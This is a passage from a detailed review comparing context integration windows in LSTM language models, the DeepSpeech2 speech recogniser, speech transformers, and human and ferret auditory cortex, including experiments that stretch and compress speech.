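After a full stop, most units had timescales near zero, including many that had kept the context for several words after a comma. The full stop seems to make the network discard most of its information about the previous sentence. A context window that shortens at a full stop is structure-yoked, meaning that its length depends on boundaries in the text, while a position-yoked window always covers the same number of words. Transformers also show effects at sentence boundaries, though researchers measured them by swapping single words rather than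 replacing the earlier context.

The forget gate makes such a reset easy, because a gate value of 0.05 at a full stop removes 95% of a difference in the cell state in one step. A linear integrator can't do this because it keeps the same share of its state at every word. The reset resembles the fast forgetting in cortex after a jump to a new segment, though in the LSTM a familiar punctuation mark is enough to cause it, without any surprise.

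The reset may be partly due to the training text. Chien and colleagues mention that the Wikipedia test set for this network consists of unrelated sentences, which is why they used the novel for this control. If the training text had the same form, as seems likely, nothing before a full stop could have helped predict what came after it, so the network would have learned to discard the previous sentence. An LSTM trained on continuous text might keep more of it.

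### Shuffling the words of the context

In all the experiments so far, the replacement was a grammatical piece of text with different words. Chien and colleagues also kept the words of the original context but shuffled their order. Most units had about the same timescale as before. But a subset that included almost all the units with long timescales had shorter timescales when the context was shuffled than when it was replaced.

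They conclude from the first result that the network's representation of context depends largely on which individual words are present. This seems stronger than the evidence allows. If the network represented only which words had occurred, shuffling them would change nothing, and there would be no difference from which to measure a timescale. Also, about 70% of the units have timescales under 3 words, so they are affected mainly by the last few words before the split, which both shuffling and replacing the context usually change. A unit that averages the last three words, ignoring their order, would give the same window under both manipulations.

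The result for units with long timescales is more informative, but it also has two explanations. Chien and colleagues suggest that these units can maintain a context for many words only if it is coherent language. Alternatively, the shuffled context may have less effect because it contains the same words as the original. For example, if a unit averages the last 20 words and the context is 12 words long, replacing the context changes the unit's response immediately. Shuffling the context has no effect for the first eight words of the shared passage, because all 12 context words are still in the window and their order doesn't affect the average. A real unit that mostly adds up information about topics could similarly seem to have a shorter window when the words are shuffled.

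Also using shuffled words from a different passage as the replacement would separate the explanations, because those words would be both incoherent and different from the original ones. The timescales should be short in this condition too if long timescales depend on coherence, but about as long as with an ordinary replacement if they depend on which words occurred.

### Controller and integrator units

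Chien and colleagues also asked whether units with long timescales have more influence on the rest of the network. In an LSTM, each unit's activity affects the input and forget gates of the other units at the next word, through weights that researchers can read directly. They counted a connection as strong if its weight was more than five standard deviations from the average of that unit's outgoing weights. Units with longer timescales tended to have more of these strong connections, with a correlation of 0.31, and the syntax unit had the most.

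Nine "controller" units with medium to long timescales had many strong connections to one another. Ten "integrator" units had the longest timescales in the network, but their outgoing weights resembled those of an average unit.

To test what these groups do, the researchers removed each one and measured how much probability the network still gave to the correct next word. For comparison, they removed the same number of random units. Over all words, removing the controllers lowered this probability much more than removing random units did, while removing the integrators lowered it less. At the last word of a sentence, removing the integrators lowered it more than removing random units did, and removing the controllers lowered it less.

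This would make sense if integrators gather information over the course of a sentence and that information becomes useful mainly near the end. But their advantage over random units at the last word was only about a third of a standard deviation across 100 batches of text, while the corresponding effect for the controllers over all words was nearly five. Chien and colleagues call the connectivity results exploratory, and they had already chosen the groups by looking at this one network.

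The link between timescale and connectivity was also absent in two other networks. The correlation was −0.10 in a fully trained GRU and −0.05 in an LSTM with 100 units per layer. Both networks predicted text much worse than the original LSTM, with perplexities of about 118 and 99 compared with 52, so the difference could come from their training as well as their design. They did reproduce the more basic findings that the second layer is more sensitive to context than the first and that only a small share of units have long timescales.

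### The earlier test based on prediction

Khandelwal and colleagues had already found that an LSTM's predictions depend on about the last 200 words of context, and on word order only within about the last 50. Most units in Chien and colleagues' LSTM have much shorter timescales. If the effect of a context halves every 7 words, less than 1% of it remains after 50 words.

The two experiments used different networks, and the training text probably explains part of the gap. Khandelwal and colleagues trained theirs on newspaper and Wikipedia articles whose sentences averaged 21 to 24 words. Two hundred words are eight or nine such sentences, so this LSTM must have kept some information from one sentence to the next. Weak traces of distant words can also improve predictions, but a half-maximum timescale excludes any effect that remains after the difference falls below half its maximum.

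The figure of 200 is also an average over very different kinds of word. When Khandelwal and colleagues shortened the context, predictions of determiners such as "the" depended only on the last 10 words, while predictions of common words depended on about 50 and those of rare words on more than 200. Changing the network's size and other settings had no clear effect on the effective context.

They also tested the order of words within a sentence separately from the order of the text as a whole. Shuffling a block of 20 words had a large effect if the block came right before the predicted word, but little effect if it was farther back. The 50-word limit comes from shuffling the whole text, so between 20 and 50 words back, the rough position of words still mattered, but their exact order within a sentence hardly did.

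The network seems to use more distant text mostly for its topic. For words in the test text that had last occurred more than 50 words earlier, deleting those earlier occurrences raised perplexity on the words by only 2%, but deleting everything more than 50 words back raised it by 12%. For words that had occurred within the last 50, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by almost 9%, and deleting the distant text raised it by about 3.5%. This makes it more plausible that the long-timescale units in the other LSTM respond to which words occurred, but Khandelwal and colleagues didn't measure single units.

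All these tests changed the context of a network that had learned from normal text, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore treat the damage they measured as an upper limit on the effect of losing context. Their LSTM's perplexity rose by 25% when they cut its context to 13 words. They compare this with another group's LSTM, which was trained with a 13-word context from the start and had a perplexity only about 8% higher than with unlimited context.

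## Placing sound segments in two contexts in a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser receives sound, in which the same word can last twice as long in one sentence as in another, whereas a language model receives one token per step however long the word would take to say. The recogniser's integration windows could have fixed lengths in milliseconds or stretch when a speaker slows down. Keshishian and colleagues measured the windows' lengths in DeepSpeech2, a speech recogniser from 2015, and then tested whether they stretch.

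They argue that distinguishing time from structure isn't meaningful in a language model, because its input already consists of words. That seems right for structures up to the size of a word. But the reset at full stops in Chien and colleagues' LSTM suggests that a language model's window can still depend on larger structures, such as sentences.

### The network

DeepSpeech2 receives a spectrogram, which gives the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. Its first two layers convolve the spectrogram across both time and frequency. According to *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which introduced the design, convolution across frequency works best in the first layers because recurrent layers don't preserve the order of the frequencies. Early layers can also skip time steps, which leaves fewer for the slower recurrent layers to process.

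In the version that Keshishian and colleagues used, five LSTM layers come next, followed by a readout that gives each letter a probability at each moment. The LSTM layers are bidirectional, meaning that half of each layer processes the recording forward and the other half processes it backward. A unit can therefore depend on later as well as earlier sound.

The researchers trained the network with 20 passes through LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, adding noise and reverberation to the recordings to make the network more robust. Its word error rate on clean test recordings was 7.6%. They also ran their measurements on an untrained network as a control.

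### Why use two contexts

*Temporal Context Invariance Reveals Neural Processing Timescales in Human Auditory Cortex* (Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues, 2019) proposed this procedure for studying the brain. It compares the responses to the same sound segment in two different contexts, because earlier scrambling experiments had measured only how strong or reliable a response was. Shuffling short pieces of sound leaves some simple features, such as the mix of frequencies, about the same on average, so a region that responds to those features will be as active as before, however long its integration window. The paper suggests that this is why primary auditory regions often show no effect of scrambling.

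For an artificial network, one can also take a mathematical shortcut and calculate how much a tiny change at each moment of the input would alter a unit's response. Keshishian and colleagues point out that in a linear system, the integration window is the stretch of input over which such changes matter. In a highly nonlinear network, it's unclear how the effects of tiny changes relate to the overall computation, so they prefer to measure the window by experiment.

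The two-context procedure measures how much sound a response depends on at a time, whereas context replacement measures the delay until the response stops depending on the old context. Suppose a unit's response is the average loudness of the sound between 500 and 550 ms ago. After a change of context, its responses take 550 ms to align, although each depends on only 50 ms of sound. In the two-context procedure, a 50 ms segment is long enough for the responses to match at one moment, because half a second after the segment ends, the response depends only on that segment. The experimenter has to try segments of different durations to find the shortest one that works.

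### Building the two sequences

Keshishian and colleagues used 23 segment durations from 20 ms to 2.48 seconds, spaced 20 ms apart at the short end and 420 ms apart at the long end.

To choose the segments, they listed the words that occur at least 100 times in the corpus and vary in duration by at least a factor of two, leaving out the shortest and longest 5% of cases. For each word, they picked up to 100 recordings of about average duration. They wanted words they could later stretch or compress without making them unnaturally long or short. This gave 6,184 recordings of 1,095 words. From each recording, they cut one segment of each duration, centred on the middle of the word. The shortest segment contains a small part of one speech sound, and the longest contains the word and several of its neighbours.

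For each duration, they joined all 6,184 segments into two sequences, each in its own random order, with a 20 ms cross-fade at every join to avoid abrupt transitions. Each segment occurs once in each sequence, almost always with different neighbours. A sequence of 20 ms segments lasts about two minutes, and one of 2.48-second segments lasts more than four hours.

The long sequences didn't fit into memory, so the researchers fed the network 48-second pieces that overlapped by 16 seconds. They discarded the responses to the first and last 8 seconds of every piece because the artificial edges might have affected them.

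### The cross-context correlation

The analysis treats each unit and each segment duration separately. The researchers take the unit's response to the first sequence and cut out the part around each segment, from one second before it starts to one second after it ends. They arrange these parts as the rows of a table, aligned to the start of the segment, with a column for every 10 ms. A second table holds the responses to the second sequence, with the segments in the same rows. The cross-context correlation at lag t compares the matching columns:

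ρ(t) = corr(A[all segments, t], B[all segments, t])

A and B are the two tables, and t is the time since the segment began. Well before the segment starts, the responses depend on unrelated sounds, so the correlation is near zero. If the unit's window is shorter than the segment, the correlation reaches 1 when the whole window lies inside the segment.

For example, if a unit averaged the loudness of the last 400 ms, and loudness varied independently from moment to moment, the correlation would equal the share of those 400 ms that lies inside the segment. For a 600 ms segment, it would rise from 0 at the start to 1 at 400 ms, stay at 1 until the segment ends, and fall to 0 at 1,000 ms. For a 200 ms segment, it would never exceed 0.5, because at least half of the averaged sound would always come from neighbouring segments.

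A unit in a bidirectional layer could instead average the 200 ms before the current moment and the 200 ms after it. Its curve would have the same shape but would start to rise 200 ms before the segment begins. Keshishian and colleagues take the highest correlation at any lag, so they don't need to know which direction a window extends or how late the response comes.

They then look at how this peak grows with segment duration. For the averaging unit, it would be 0.25 at 100 ms, 0.5 at 200 ms and 1 from 400 ms onwards. They define the integration window as the duration at which the peak reaches 0.75, interpolating between the durations they tested. If the peak is 0.70 at 280 ms and 0.80 at 340 ms, for example, the window is 310 ms. The averaging unit's window would be 300 ms, shorter than the 400 ms it averages over. A higher threshold would give a longer window, but Keshishian and colleagues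 report that their results were otherwise robust to the choice of threshold.

For one unit in the first LSTM layer, the peak correlation was already close to 1 with 160 ms segments. One unit in the fifth LSTM layer needed much longer segments to reach that level, and its correlation rose and fell more slowly.

The peak levelled off above 0.9 for 98.9% of units across the network, so nearly every unit had a limited window, although the LSTM layers could in principle use the whole recording. If an LSTM unit had kept a strong trace of everything in the recording, its peak would have levelled off well below 1 however long the segments were, and it might never have reached the threshold. Sound from outside the longest segments may still have a small effect, since a peak just above 0.9 is still below 1.

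### A check with known windows

*Example Toy.ipynb*, a demonstration included with the researchers' software, applies the procedure to five simple filters whose windows can be calculated from their formulas. The true windows range from 79 ms to about 1.2 seconds, and the estimates match them closely.

The demonstration uses a correlation threshold of 0.98 instead of 0.75, and it defines a filter's true window as the time that contains 90% of its area. The close match in milliseconds partly depends on these two choices. The filters all have the same shape and differ only in how stretched they are, so other thresholds should also give estimates in roughly the right proportions. This supports using the procedure to compare layers, but the filters are linear, so the demonstration doesn't test how well the procedure works for the nonlinear units of a speech recogniser.

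The software, naplab's *PyTCI*, isn't suitable for brain recordings, because noise distorts the estimate. A trained network always gives the same response to the same input, so only the surroundings can lower the correlation. In a brain, the response to a segment varies even when the surroundings stay the same, and a fixed threshold would count this variation as an effect of context.

### What training does to the windows

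In the trained network, the median window was 58 ms in the first convolutional layer, about the length of a single phoneme, and 592 ms in the fifth LSTM layer, longer than many words.

In the untrained network, window length varied little between layers. The medians of the five LSTM layers ranged from 167 to 204 ms. Training shortened the windows in the layers from the first convolutional layer through the second LSTM layer, and lengthened them from the third LSTM layer through the readout.

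This is the control that Chien and colleagues' study of language models lacked. Stacking layers did little to lengthen windows in this network, so nearly all of the difference in window length among the LSTM layers must come from training. After training, the early layers used less of the surrounding sound than they did with random weights, so training didn't simply teach the network to remember more. One plausible reason is that averaging over 200 ms blurs brief sounds that the recogniser has to tell apart, but the experiment doesn't test this.

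The untrained windows depend on how the random weights are chosen as well as on the architecture. For example, starting the forget gates near 0.9 instead of 0.5 could have given longer untrained windows, and training might then have shortened the windows in more layers. The choice of initial weights less easily explains why window length is nearly flat across layers before training but increases tenfold across them afterwards.

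The statistical tests compare the units of one trained network with those of one untrained network. They show that the two sets of windows differ, which is unsurprising with so many units. Keshishian and colleagues show the spread across units but report no repeated training runs, so the results don't show how much the windows would vary if they trained the same design again from different random weights.

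### Stretched and compressed speech

A window of 592 ms might be time-yoked, meaning it always covers 592 ms of sound. Or it might be structure-yoked, meaning it covers a fixed amount of speech, such as a word and part of the next, which lasts 592 ms only at one speaking rate.

To tell these apart, Keshishian and colleagues stretched or compressed the speech by 20% without changing its pitch, and measured all the windows again. Stretching lengthens every phoneme, syllable and word by the same proportion, so the researchers don't need to know which of these a unit responds to. A time-yoked window should stay the same, and a structure-yoked one should lengthen by 20%. They express the result as an adaptation index:

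adaptation index = (I_mod / I_ref − 1) / (D_mod / D_ref − 1)

I_mod is the window for stretched or compressed speech and I_ref is the window for natural speech. D_mod / D_ref is the ratio of the speech durations, which is 1.2 for speech stretched by 20%. The index is 0 for a time-yoked window and 1 for a fully structure-yoked one.

For example, if stretching speech by 20% lengthens the window by 16%, from 400 to 464 ms, the index is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. The formula also works for compression, where both changes are negative. If compressed speech lasts 80% as long and the window shrinks from 400 to 350 ms, the index is −0.125/−0.20, or about 0.63.

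The median indices changed sharply between the first and the third LSTM layer:

| Layer | Stretched speech | Compressed speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First LSTM layer | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Third LSTM layer | 0.84 | 0.63 |

When the speech became 20% longer, a typical window in the first LSTM layer grew by about 4% and one in the third by about 17%. Windows in the untrained network barely changed, so neither the stretching method nor the architecture lengthens windows by itself.

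From the second LSTM layer onwards, the windows adapted slightly better to stretched speech than to compressed speech. The network also recognised stretched speech better, with a word error rate of 8.3%, compared with 10.4% for compressed speech. Keshishian and colleagues suggest that the two differences might be related, but two altered speeds are too few to confirm this.

A 20% change is small when the window is short. A 5 ms error in measuring a 58 ms window would shift its index by 0.43, while the same error in a 592 ms window would shift it by only 0.04. Random errors largely cancel in a median over many units, but the index for a single early unit could be misleading. The researchers got similar results with other amounts of stretching and with a different stretching method. Their plots of individual units use speech stretched by 60%, which makes the difference easier to see. Windows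 in the first convolutional layer stayed about as long as for natural speech, while windows in the fourth LSTM layer grew by nearly 60%.

A later analysis used an even larger change. Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024), in *Time-yoked integration throughout human auditory cortex*, stretched and compressed speech by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so that everything in the stretched version lasted three times as long as in the compressed one. People can still understand both versions. Their index compares the two versions directly, on a logarithmic scale:

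structure-yoking index = log(I_stretched / I_compressed) / log 3

If a window lasts 300 ms in compressed speech and 600 ms in stretched speech, the index is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. In DeepSpeech2, the windows again shifted clearly from time-yoked in early layers to structure-yoked in late layers, but in the untrained network they did not.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues conclude that the network learned this from the varying durations of natural speech, since it had never been trained on stretched or compressed recordings. The untrained control shows that training is necessary, but not which property of the training speech matters. Researchers could test this by training a second network on speech in which each phoneme always has the same duration. If varying durations are the cause, its late windows should adapt much less.

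### What a window that stretches could mean

An index near 1 can't distinguish a window that follows phonemes from one that follows syllables or words, because uniform stretching lengthens all three together. A unit that integrates over six phonemes would get the same index as one that integrates over a single long word.

A unit might not need to represent any of these structures. Suppose it averages the sound since the last five large changes in the spectrum. If such changes come every 80 ms, its window is about 400 ms, and if the speech is 20% slower, the window is about 480 ms. The index is 1, although the unit only detects changes and would do the same for music or birdsong. Sabat and colleagues, who ran a similar test on ferrets, use the term "rate-yoked" for a window that scales with the speed of the sound. That term fits the measurement equally well and assumes less about what the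 unit represents.

Late layers of DeepSpeech2 may well use phonemes or words, because the network has to produce correctly spelled text. But the stretching test shows only that their windows scale with the speed of speech. It doesn't show that listeners' brains recognise speech in the same way. In human and ferret auditory cortex, windows hardly changed when the researchers stretched or compressed the sound.

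### Recurrent and convolutional networks

DeepSpeech2 has convolutional layers at the bottom and recurrent layers above them, so the layer gradient might depend on this combination. Recurrent layers may adapt well to speaking speed because an LSTM computes its gates from the input at every step and can learn to adjust how long it keeps a stored value. For example, if a forget gate is 0.9 and each step lasts 10 ms, a stored value halves after about 66 ms. To keep the value 20% longer in slower speech, the gate only has to rise to about 0.916.

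Keshishian and colleagues therefore trained two more recognisers, one with seven bidirectional LSTM layers and no convolution, and one that was purely convolutional with residual connections. They based the convolutional network on an existing design called QuartzNet, because adding more of DeepSpeech2's own convolutional layers gave a network that performed very badly. They compared the networks at the stage of training where each one's word error rate was closest to 10%, because otherwise differences in the windows could have come from one network being a better recogniser. DeepSpeech2 and the recurrent network reached that stage after 10 passes through the training data, and the convolutional network after 50.

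In both new networks, later layers had substantially longer windows, and these windows adapted more to the speed of speech. The adaptation was weaker in the convolutional network than in the other two. The pattern therefore doesn't require recurrence, although recurrence seems to make adaptation easier. But there was only one network of each kind, and the convolutional network also differed in its residual connections, number of layers and length of training, so it's hard to be sure that recurrence explains the difference.

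Windows in a convolutional network can adapt even though its kernels have a fixed width, because the kernels fix only the maximum reach. The network has five blocks of five convolutional layers with kernels of width 41, and by the formula n(k−1)+1, these 25 layers can together cover at least 1,001 time steps. A unit's response could depend on the sound since the most recent pause, as long as the pause lies within that reach. The part of the sound that matters would then be longer in slow speech and shorter in fast speech.

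### Natural surroundings and other controls

Random sequences of speech fragments sound nothing like speech, especially when the fragments last 20 ms. A network trained on audiobooks might respond unusually to these sequences, for instance by discarding its stored context at every join, which would make its windows seem shorter than they are in normal speech.

To check this, Keshishian and colleagues replaced one of the two random contexts with the segment's natural context. They took the short segment from the middle of a longer one, keeping the speech around it, and compared the network's response with its response to the same segment among random neighbours. If the network used much more context in normal speech, the natural surroundings should have changed the response and lowered the correlation. The windows and adaptation indices were similar to those from two random contexts. This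 makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because one of the two contexts must still be random for there to be a comparison.

The results were also similar for a version of DeepSpeech2 that the researchers trained to output whole words instead of letters. This suggests that the long integration windows in the late layers did not come from learning English spelling.

Another control compared frequent words with infrequent ones, because a network might learn the typical durations of very common words individually and adapt its windows only to those. The researchers matched the two sets closely in average duration, at 368 ms for the frequent words and 384 ms for the infrequent ones. The frequent words occurred about seven times as often, but the windows and their adaptation were about the same in both sets. However, even the infrequent words occurred at least 100 times in the corpus,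 so the comparison provides little evidence about words that the network has rarely or never encountered.

### Limits of the experiment

Keshishian and colleagues note that uniform stretching is unnatural. People who speak more slowly don't lengthen every sound by the same proportion, and the network learned from human speech. Its windows might adapt more fully to natural changes in speed, so the measured indices could be too low. Testing this would require recordings of the same words at several natural speaking rates. The researchers would also need to know which structure a unit follows, such as phonemes or words, because these would no longer lengthen by the same proportion.

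They also tested only a few architectures and tasks, and used only speech. They name speaker recognition and music as obvious extensions. A network that identifies speakers might need long windows but gain little from tying them to words, so testing one could show whether long windows and structure-yoked windows always develop together.

None of their networks used attention, but researchers have since studied attention-based models with other methods. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025) reports that later layers of the speech transformers Whisper and WavLM reflect longer stretches of sound in less detail.

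## The same sound test in human and ferret auditory cortex

Norman-Haignere, Long and colleagues developed the two-context test for the brain and published their human results in 2022 in *Multiscale temporal integration organizes hierarchical computation in human auditory cortex*. Each of their electrodes recorded the combined activity of thousands of neurons. According to Sabat and colleagues, who later ran the test on ferrets, the human windows ranged from about 50 to 400 ms. They were longest outside primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound. Responses with windows longer than about 200 ms were strongly selective for speech and music.

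A window of 200 ms is about as long as a syllable. But as with DeepSpeech2, the length alone doesn't show whether the window varies with syllable duration or covers a fixed amount of time. Later experiments in humans and ferrets tested this by stretching and compressing sounds.

### Allowing for noise

Brain responses are noisy, so researchers play each sequence at least twice and correlate the responses to get a noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.4 at some moment and the correlation between responses to the same sound in two different contexts is also 0.4, the context made no measurable difference.

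They then look for the window that best explains the correlations at all segment durations and lags together. The window has a smooth shape (a Gamma distribution), and for each candidate window the predicted correlation is

predicted correlation = noise ceiling · s² / (s² + n₁² + n₂² + …)

Here s is the part of the window that overlaps the shared segment, and n₁, n₂, … are the parts that overlap neighbouring segments. The formula squares them because a correlation depends on variances. If three quarters of the window lies on the shared segment and a quarter lies on one neighbour, the fraction is 0.5625/0.625, or 0.9. With a noise ceiling of 0.4, the predicted correlation is 0.36. The researchers report the window's width as the shortest interval that contains 75% of its weight.

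Sabat and colleagues acknowledge that this correction treats a change in response between the first and second playing of a sequence as noise, even when the response changes because the animal has learned something.

### One story at two speeds

Norman-Haignere, Keshishian and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal integration in human auditory cortex is predominantly yoked to absolute time*, tested 15 epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to locate their seizures. The patients heard pieces of a spoken story at the same two speeds used to test DeepSpeech2, so every speech sound lasted three times as long in the slow version. Natural speech varies even more. In the LibriSpeech recordings, the longest examples of a typical phoneme last about six times as long as the shortest, even after excluding the most extreme 5%.

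The segments lasted 37, 111, 333, 1,000 or 3,000 ms. Each duration is about three times the one before, so a structure-yoked response that needs 111 ms segments in fast speech should need 333 ms segments in slow speech. A 27-second sequence contains about 730 of the shortest segments but only nine of the longest, so the experiment could measure windows of less than a second but not of several seconds.

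For each electrode, the researchers measured signal strength between 70 and 140 Hz, which reflects the activity of nearby neurons. Extracting this signal blurs it by about 19 ms, which barely changes the estimated windows. Slower brain rhythms need longer filters, which would have made the windows look longer and more time-yoked than they were.

The researchers grouped the electrodes by distance from primary auditory cortex into three rings, each 10 mm wide. Averaged over both speeds, the median window lengthened about threefold with distance, from 80 ms in the nearest ring to 130 ms in the next and 272 ms in the farthest.

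The windows barely changed with the speed of speech. Across 110 electrodes, the median window was about 4% longer for slow speech than for fast speech, which gives a structure-yoking index of 0.04. A window of 200 ms in fast speech would last about 208 ms in slow speech, whereas a fully structure-yoked window would last 600 ms. The increase was statistically significant, but even the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to an increase of only 12%.

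The index didn't increase with distance from primary auditory cortex or with the length of the window. The confidence interval allows for an increase with distance of at most about 0.2 over 20 mm, which is smaller than the change between DeepSpeech2's first and third LSTM layers.

*Nature Neuroscience* published the final version in September 2025. According to its abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Speeding Up Speech Doesn’t Speed Up Brain Processing*, the windows are "slightly longer" for stretched speech, by about 5% of the change in the duration of speech structures. Uniform stretching isn't entirely natural, but Norman-Haignere and colleagues argue that the brain's mechanisms for recognising speech must still be working, because people still understand speech at these speeds.

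### Responses that stretch without longer windows

These results may seem to contradict earlier ones. In *Temporal scaling of neural responses to compressed and dilated natural speech* (2014), Lerner, Honey and colleagues found that neural responses unfold more slowly when speech slows down.

Norman-Haignere and colleagues found this in their own recordings. They stretched each response to fast speech threefold and correlated it with the response to slow speech. The median noise-corrected correlation was 0.47 near primary auditory cortex and 0.39 in the ring farthest from it.

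But a response can stretch in this way while its window stays fixed. Suppose a neuron's activity follows the loudness of the last 50 ms. If a word lasts three times as long, its loudness takes three times as long to rise and fall, and so does the neuron's activity, although the window is still 50 ms. All layers of DeepSpeech2 showed the same effect, including those of the untrained network, whose windows don't adapt to speed. A stretched response is therefore poor evidence that the window has stretched.

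### Single neurons and small groups in ferrets

An electrode that averages over thousands of neurons can hide differences between them. Each neuron might have a fixed window of its own length, or its window might change with the sound. To measure at a finer scale, Sabat and colleagues implanted microelectrodes in the auditory cortex of ferrets.

In the first experiment, the researchers played three awake ferrets segments of speech, music and ferret calls, each about 16 to 500 ms long. They recorded multi-units, the combined spikes of a few neurons close to an electrode. For nearly all of the 345 multi-units, the cross-context correlation reached the noise ceiling at some segment duration. It then stayed there until the segment ended, which suggests that each window is one continuous stretch of sound.

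Windows ranged from about 15 to 150 ms. The median was 31 ms in primary auditory cortex and 54 ms outside it, and windows were longer outside it for all three kinds of sound.

A second experiment recorded 231 single neurons in five other ferrets. Windows were again nearly twice as long outside primary auditory cortex, but they differed little between the layers of the cortex, which are stacked sheets of cells within a region. The median window was only about 5 ms shorter in the deepest layers. Signals pass between these layers too, so an extra stage of processing doesn't necessarily lengthen the window much. The untrained DeepSpeech2 also had windows of nearly equal length in all its LSTM layers.

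For the third experiment, Sabat and colleagues stretched and compressed speech and ferret calls by a factor of 2. They recorded 117 multi-units (small groups of neurons) outside primary auditory cortex, where they thought integration windows were most likely to change with the speed of the sounds. The evidence on speed comes from these groups, although the paper describes its results as being about neurons in general.

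On average, windows were about 12% longer for stretched sounds than for the originals, but they were also about 8% longer for compressed sounds. If the windows stretched and compressed with the sounds, they should have been shorter for compressed sounds. The combined effect of speed fell just short of statistical significance.

The difference between the stretched and compressed conditions gives an index of about 0.06 if the sounds differed twofold in duration, or 0.03 if they differed fourfold. The paper gives both ratios for the difference in duration, but the index is close to zero either way.

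The index varied a lot between multi-units, so some of them might have followed the speed even though most did not. To check this, Sabat and colleagues estimated the overall window lengths and the indices separately from each half of the data. The correlation between halves was 0.72 for the window lengths but only 0.09 for the indices, so most of the variation in the index was noise. A few multi-units could still have followed the speed without this test detecting them, but a large group should have produced a clear correlation.

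Human windows are several times longer than ferret windows. Sabat and colleagues suggest that differences between the electrodes or between the species could explain this. Ferret auditory cortex doesn't have the strong selectivity for speech and music found at long windows in humans, so humans' longer windows may have developed to process those sounds. *Evidence for evolutionary divergence in temporal integration windows between human and monkey* (2026), a review of research on humans, macaques and marmosets, also finds evidence that species differ.

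### Where the recogniser and the brain differ

Windows lengthen from early to late stages in DeepSpeech2 and in both species, but they follow the speed of speech only in the recogniser:

| System | Median window, early stage | Median window, late stage | Yoking index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSpeech2 | 58 ms | 592 ms | about 0.2 in the first LSTM layer, 0.63 to 0.84 in the third |
| Human auditory cortex | 80 ms | 272 ms | 0.04, with no clear increase |
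| Ferret auditory cortex | 31 ms | 54 ms | about 0.03 to 0.06, late stage only |

The window lengths are best compared within each row. The recogniser's window is the segment duration at which the correlation reaches 0.75, while the brain's window is the interval that contains 75% of the fitted curve. These two definitions can give different lengths for the same response.

A window of fixed duration contains less speech when someone talks slowly. If phonemes last 80 ms on average, a 270 ms window covers between three and four of them. It would cover about two in the stretched version of the story and almost six in the compressed version. Norman-Haignere and colleagues argue that a fixed window is a problem for models of auditory cortex that combine a set number of phonemes or words, because the window in those models gets longer when speech slows down.

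The result also counts against a simple version of the idea that auditory cortex resets its context at boundaries, as Chien and colleagues' LSTM does at full stops. If a window in auditory cortex always reached back to the last word or sentence boundary, it would lengthen when speech slowed, because the boundary would be farther away in time. Norman-Haignere and colleagues still think smaller changes at boundaries are possible.

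Auditory cortex may still represent phonemes or words, because a neuron with a window of fixed length can respond selectively to a phoneme that fits inside it. But the human results show that windows can lengthen threefold across a hierarchy without becoming tied to speech structures.

### Why they might differ

The test may work for networks but miss structure-yoked windows in noisy recordings. Norman-Haignere and colleagues couldn't run the window-fitting procedure on DeepSpeech2, because its units also respond to later sound and the fitted window can only extend into the past. Instead, they ran it on two simpler models fitted to recordings from human patients. One added up sound energy over a fixed time, and the other added up phonemes over a window that stretched with the speech. The procedure correctly identified the first as time-yoked and the second as structure-yoked.

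Noise is also unlikely to explain the low values, because random errors should spread the index in both directions rather than move the median from near 1 to near 0.

Placing segments among random neighbours could have disrupted a process that only operates in normal speech. To check this, Sabat and colleagues compared each segment in its natural surroundings with the same segment among random neighbours, as Keshishian and colleagues had done for the recogniser. In 80 multi-units, neither the surroundings nor the speed had a significant effect on the windows. In the human study, the results were also very similar when they came only from comparisons between natural and random surroundings.

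The difference may instead come from what the network learns to do. DeepSpeech2 has to produce the same letters whether someone says a word quickly or slowly, while auditory cortex has to process every kind of sound and later regions can handle words. Unfamiliarity with speech can't fully explain the ferret results, because the ferrets' windows stayed fixed for ferret calls too. Training produced DeepSpeech2's adaptation, but these experiments don't include the same network trained on a different task. Attention might also matter. Performing a task can change which sounds a neuron responds to, but Sabat and colleagues didn't test whether it also changes the neuron's window.

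DeepSpeech2 also has the advantage of being able to use the end of a word when it processes the beginning. A neuron has to respond before the word is over, when it's harder to tell how slowly someone is speaking. Running the stretching test on a recogniser that uses only past sound would show how much this advantage matters.

The recordings may also have missed regions that align their windows with speech structures. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that these could include the superior temporal sulcus, a groove below the area where they found the longest windows, and regions beyond auditory cortex. Scrambled-story experiments indicate that such regions integrate over several seconds, which is too long for this version of the test. In the University of Rochester's *Millisecond Windows of Time May Be Key to How We Hear*, Nima Mesgarani, a senior author of the study, similarly describes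 auditory cortex as providing a consistently timed stream of information that higher regions must interpret.

Some preliminary evidence supports this explanation. *Dynamic temporal integration of speech structure in the human brain*, the abstract of a 2024 US National Institutes of Health grant to Norman-Haignere, mentions early data showing strong structure yoking in the superior temporal sulcus and only weak yoking in the neighbouring superior temporal gyrus. If that result holds up, the brain makes a transition similar to DeepSpeech2's, but only beyond auditory cortex.

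## How much context speech transformers use

DeepSpeech2 has no attention, but newer speech models are often transformers, in which every layer can draw on the whole recording. Meng and colleagues measured how much of the recording wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM use. They cut off the audio surrounding each moment, or calculated the effect of tiny changes to that audio, rather than shuffling it.

Each model has a few convolutional layers followed by 12 transformer layers. The models were trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks without transcripts, which is called self-supervised training. During training, parts of a recording are hidden and the model has to predict what was there. *INSIDESSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) explains that wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the right sound unit for a hidden moment from a set that includes wrong ones. HuBERT instead predicts a label that a clustering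 program assigned to that moment beforehand. WavLM does the same as HuBERT, but with noise or a second voice added to the recording. Each layer outputs a vector of 768 numbers for every 20 ms of sound (a frame).

### Cutting off the context

The truncation method runs the model on the full recording and again on a short clip that contains only one frame and the W frames on either side of it. It then compares the two vectors for that frame:

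change = distance(vector from full recording, vector from clip)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over all frames. Their test recordings of newspaper text read aloud average 7.8 seconds, or 390 frames, so each clip length requires about 390 runs per recording.

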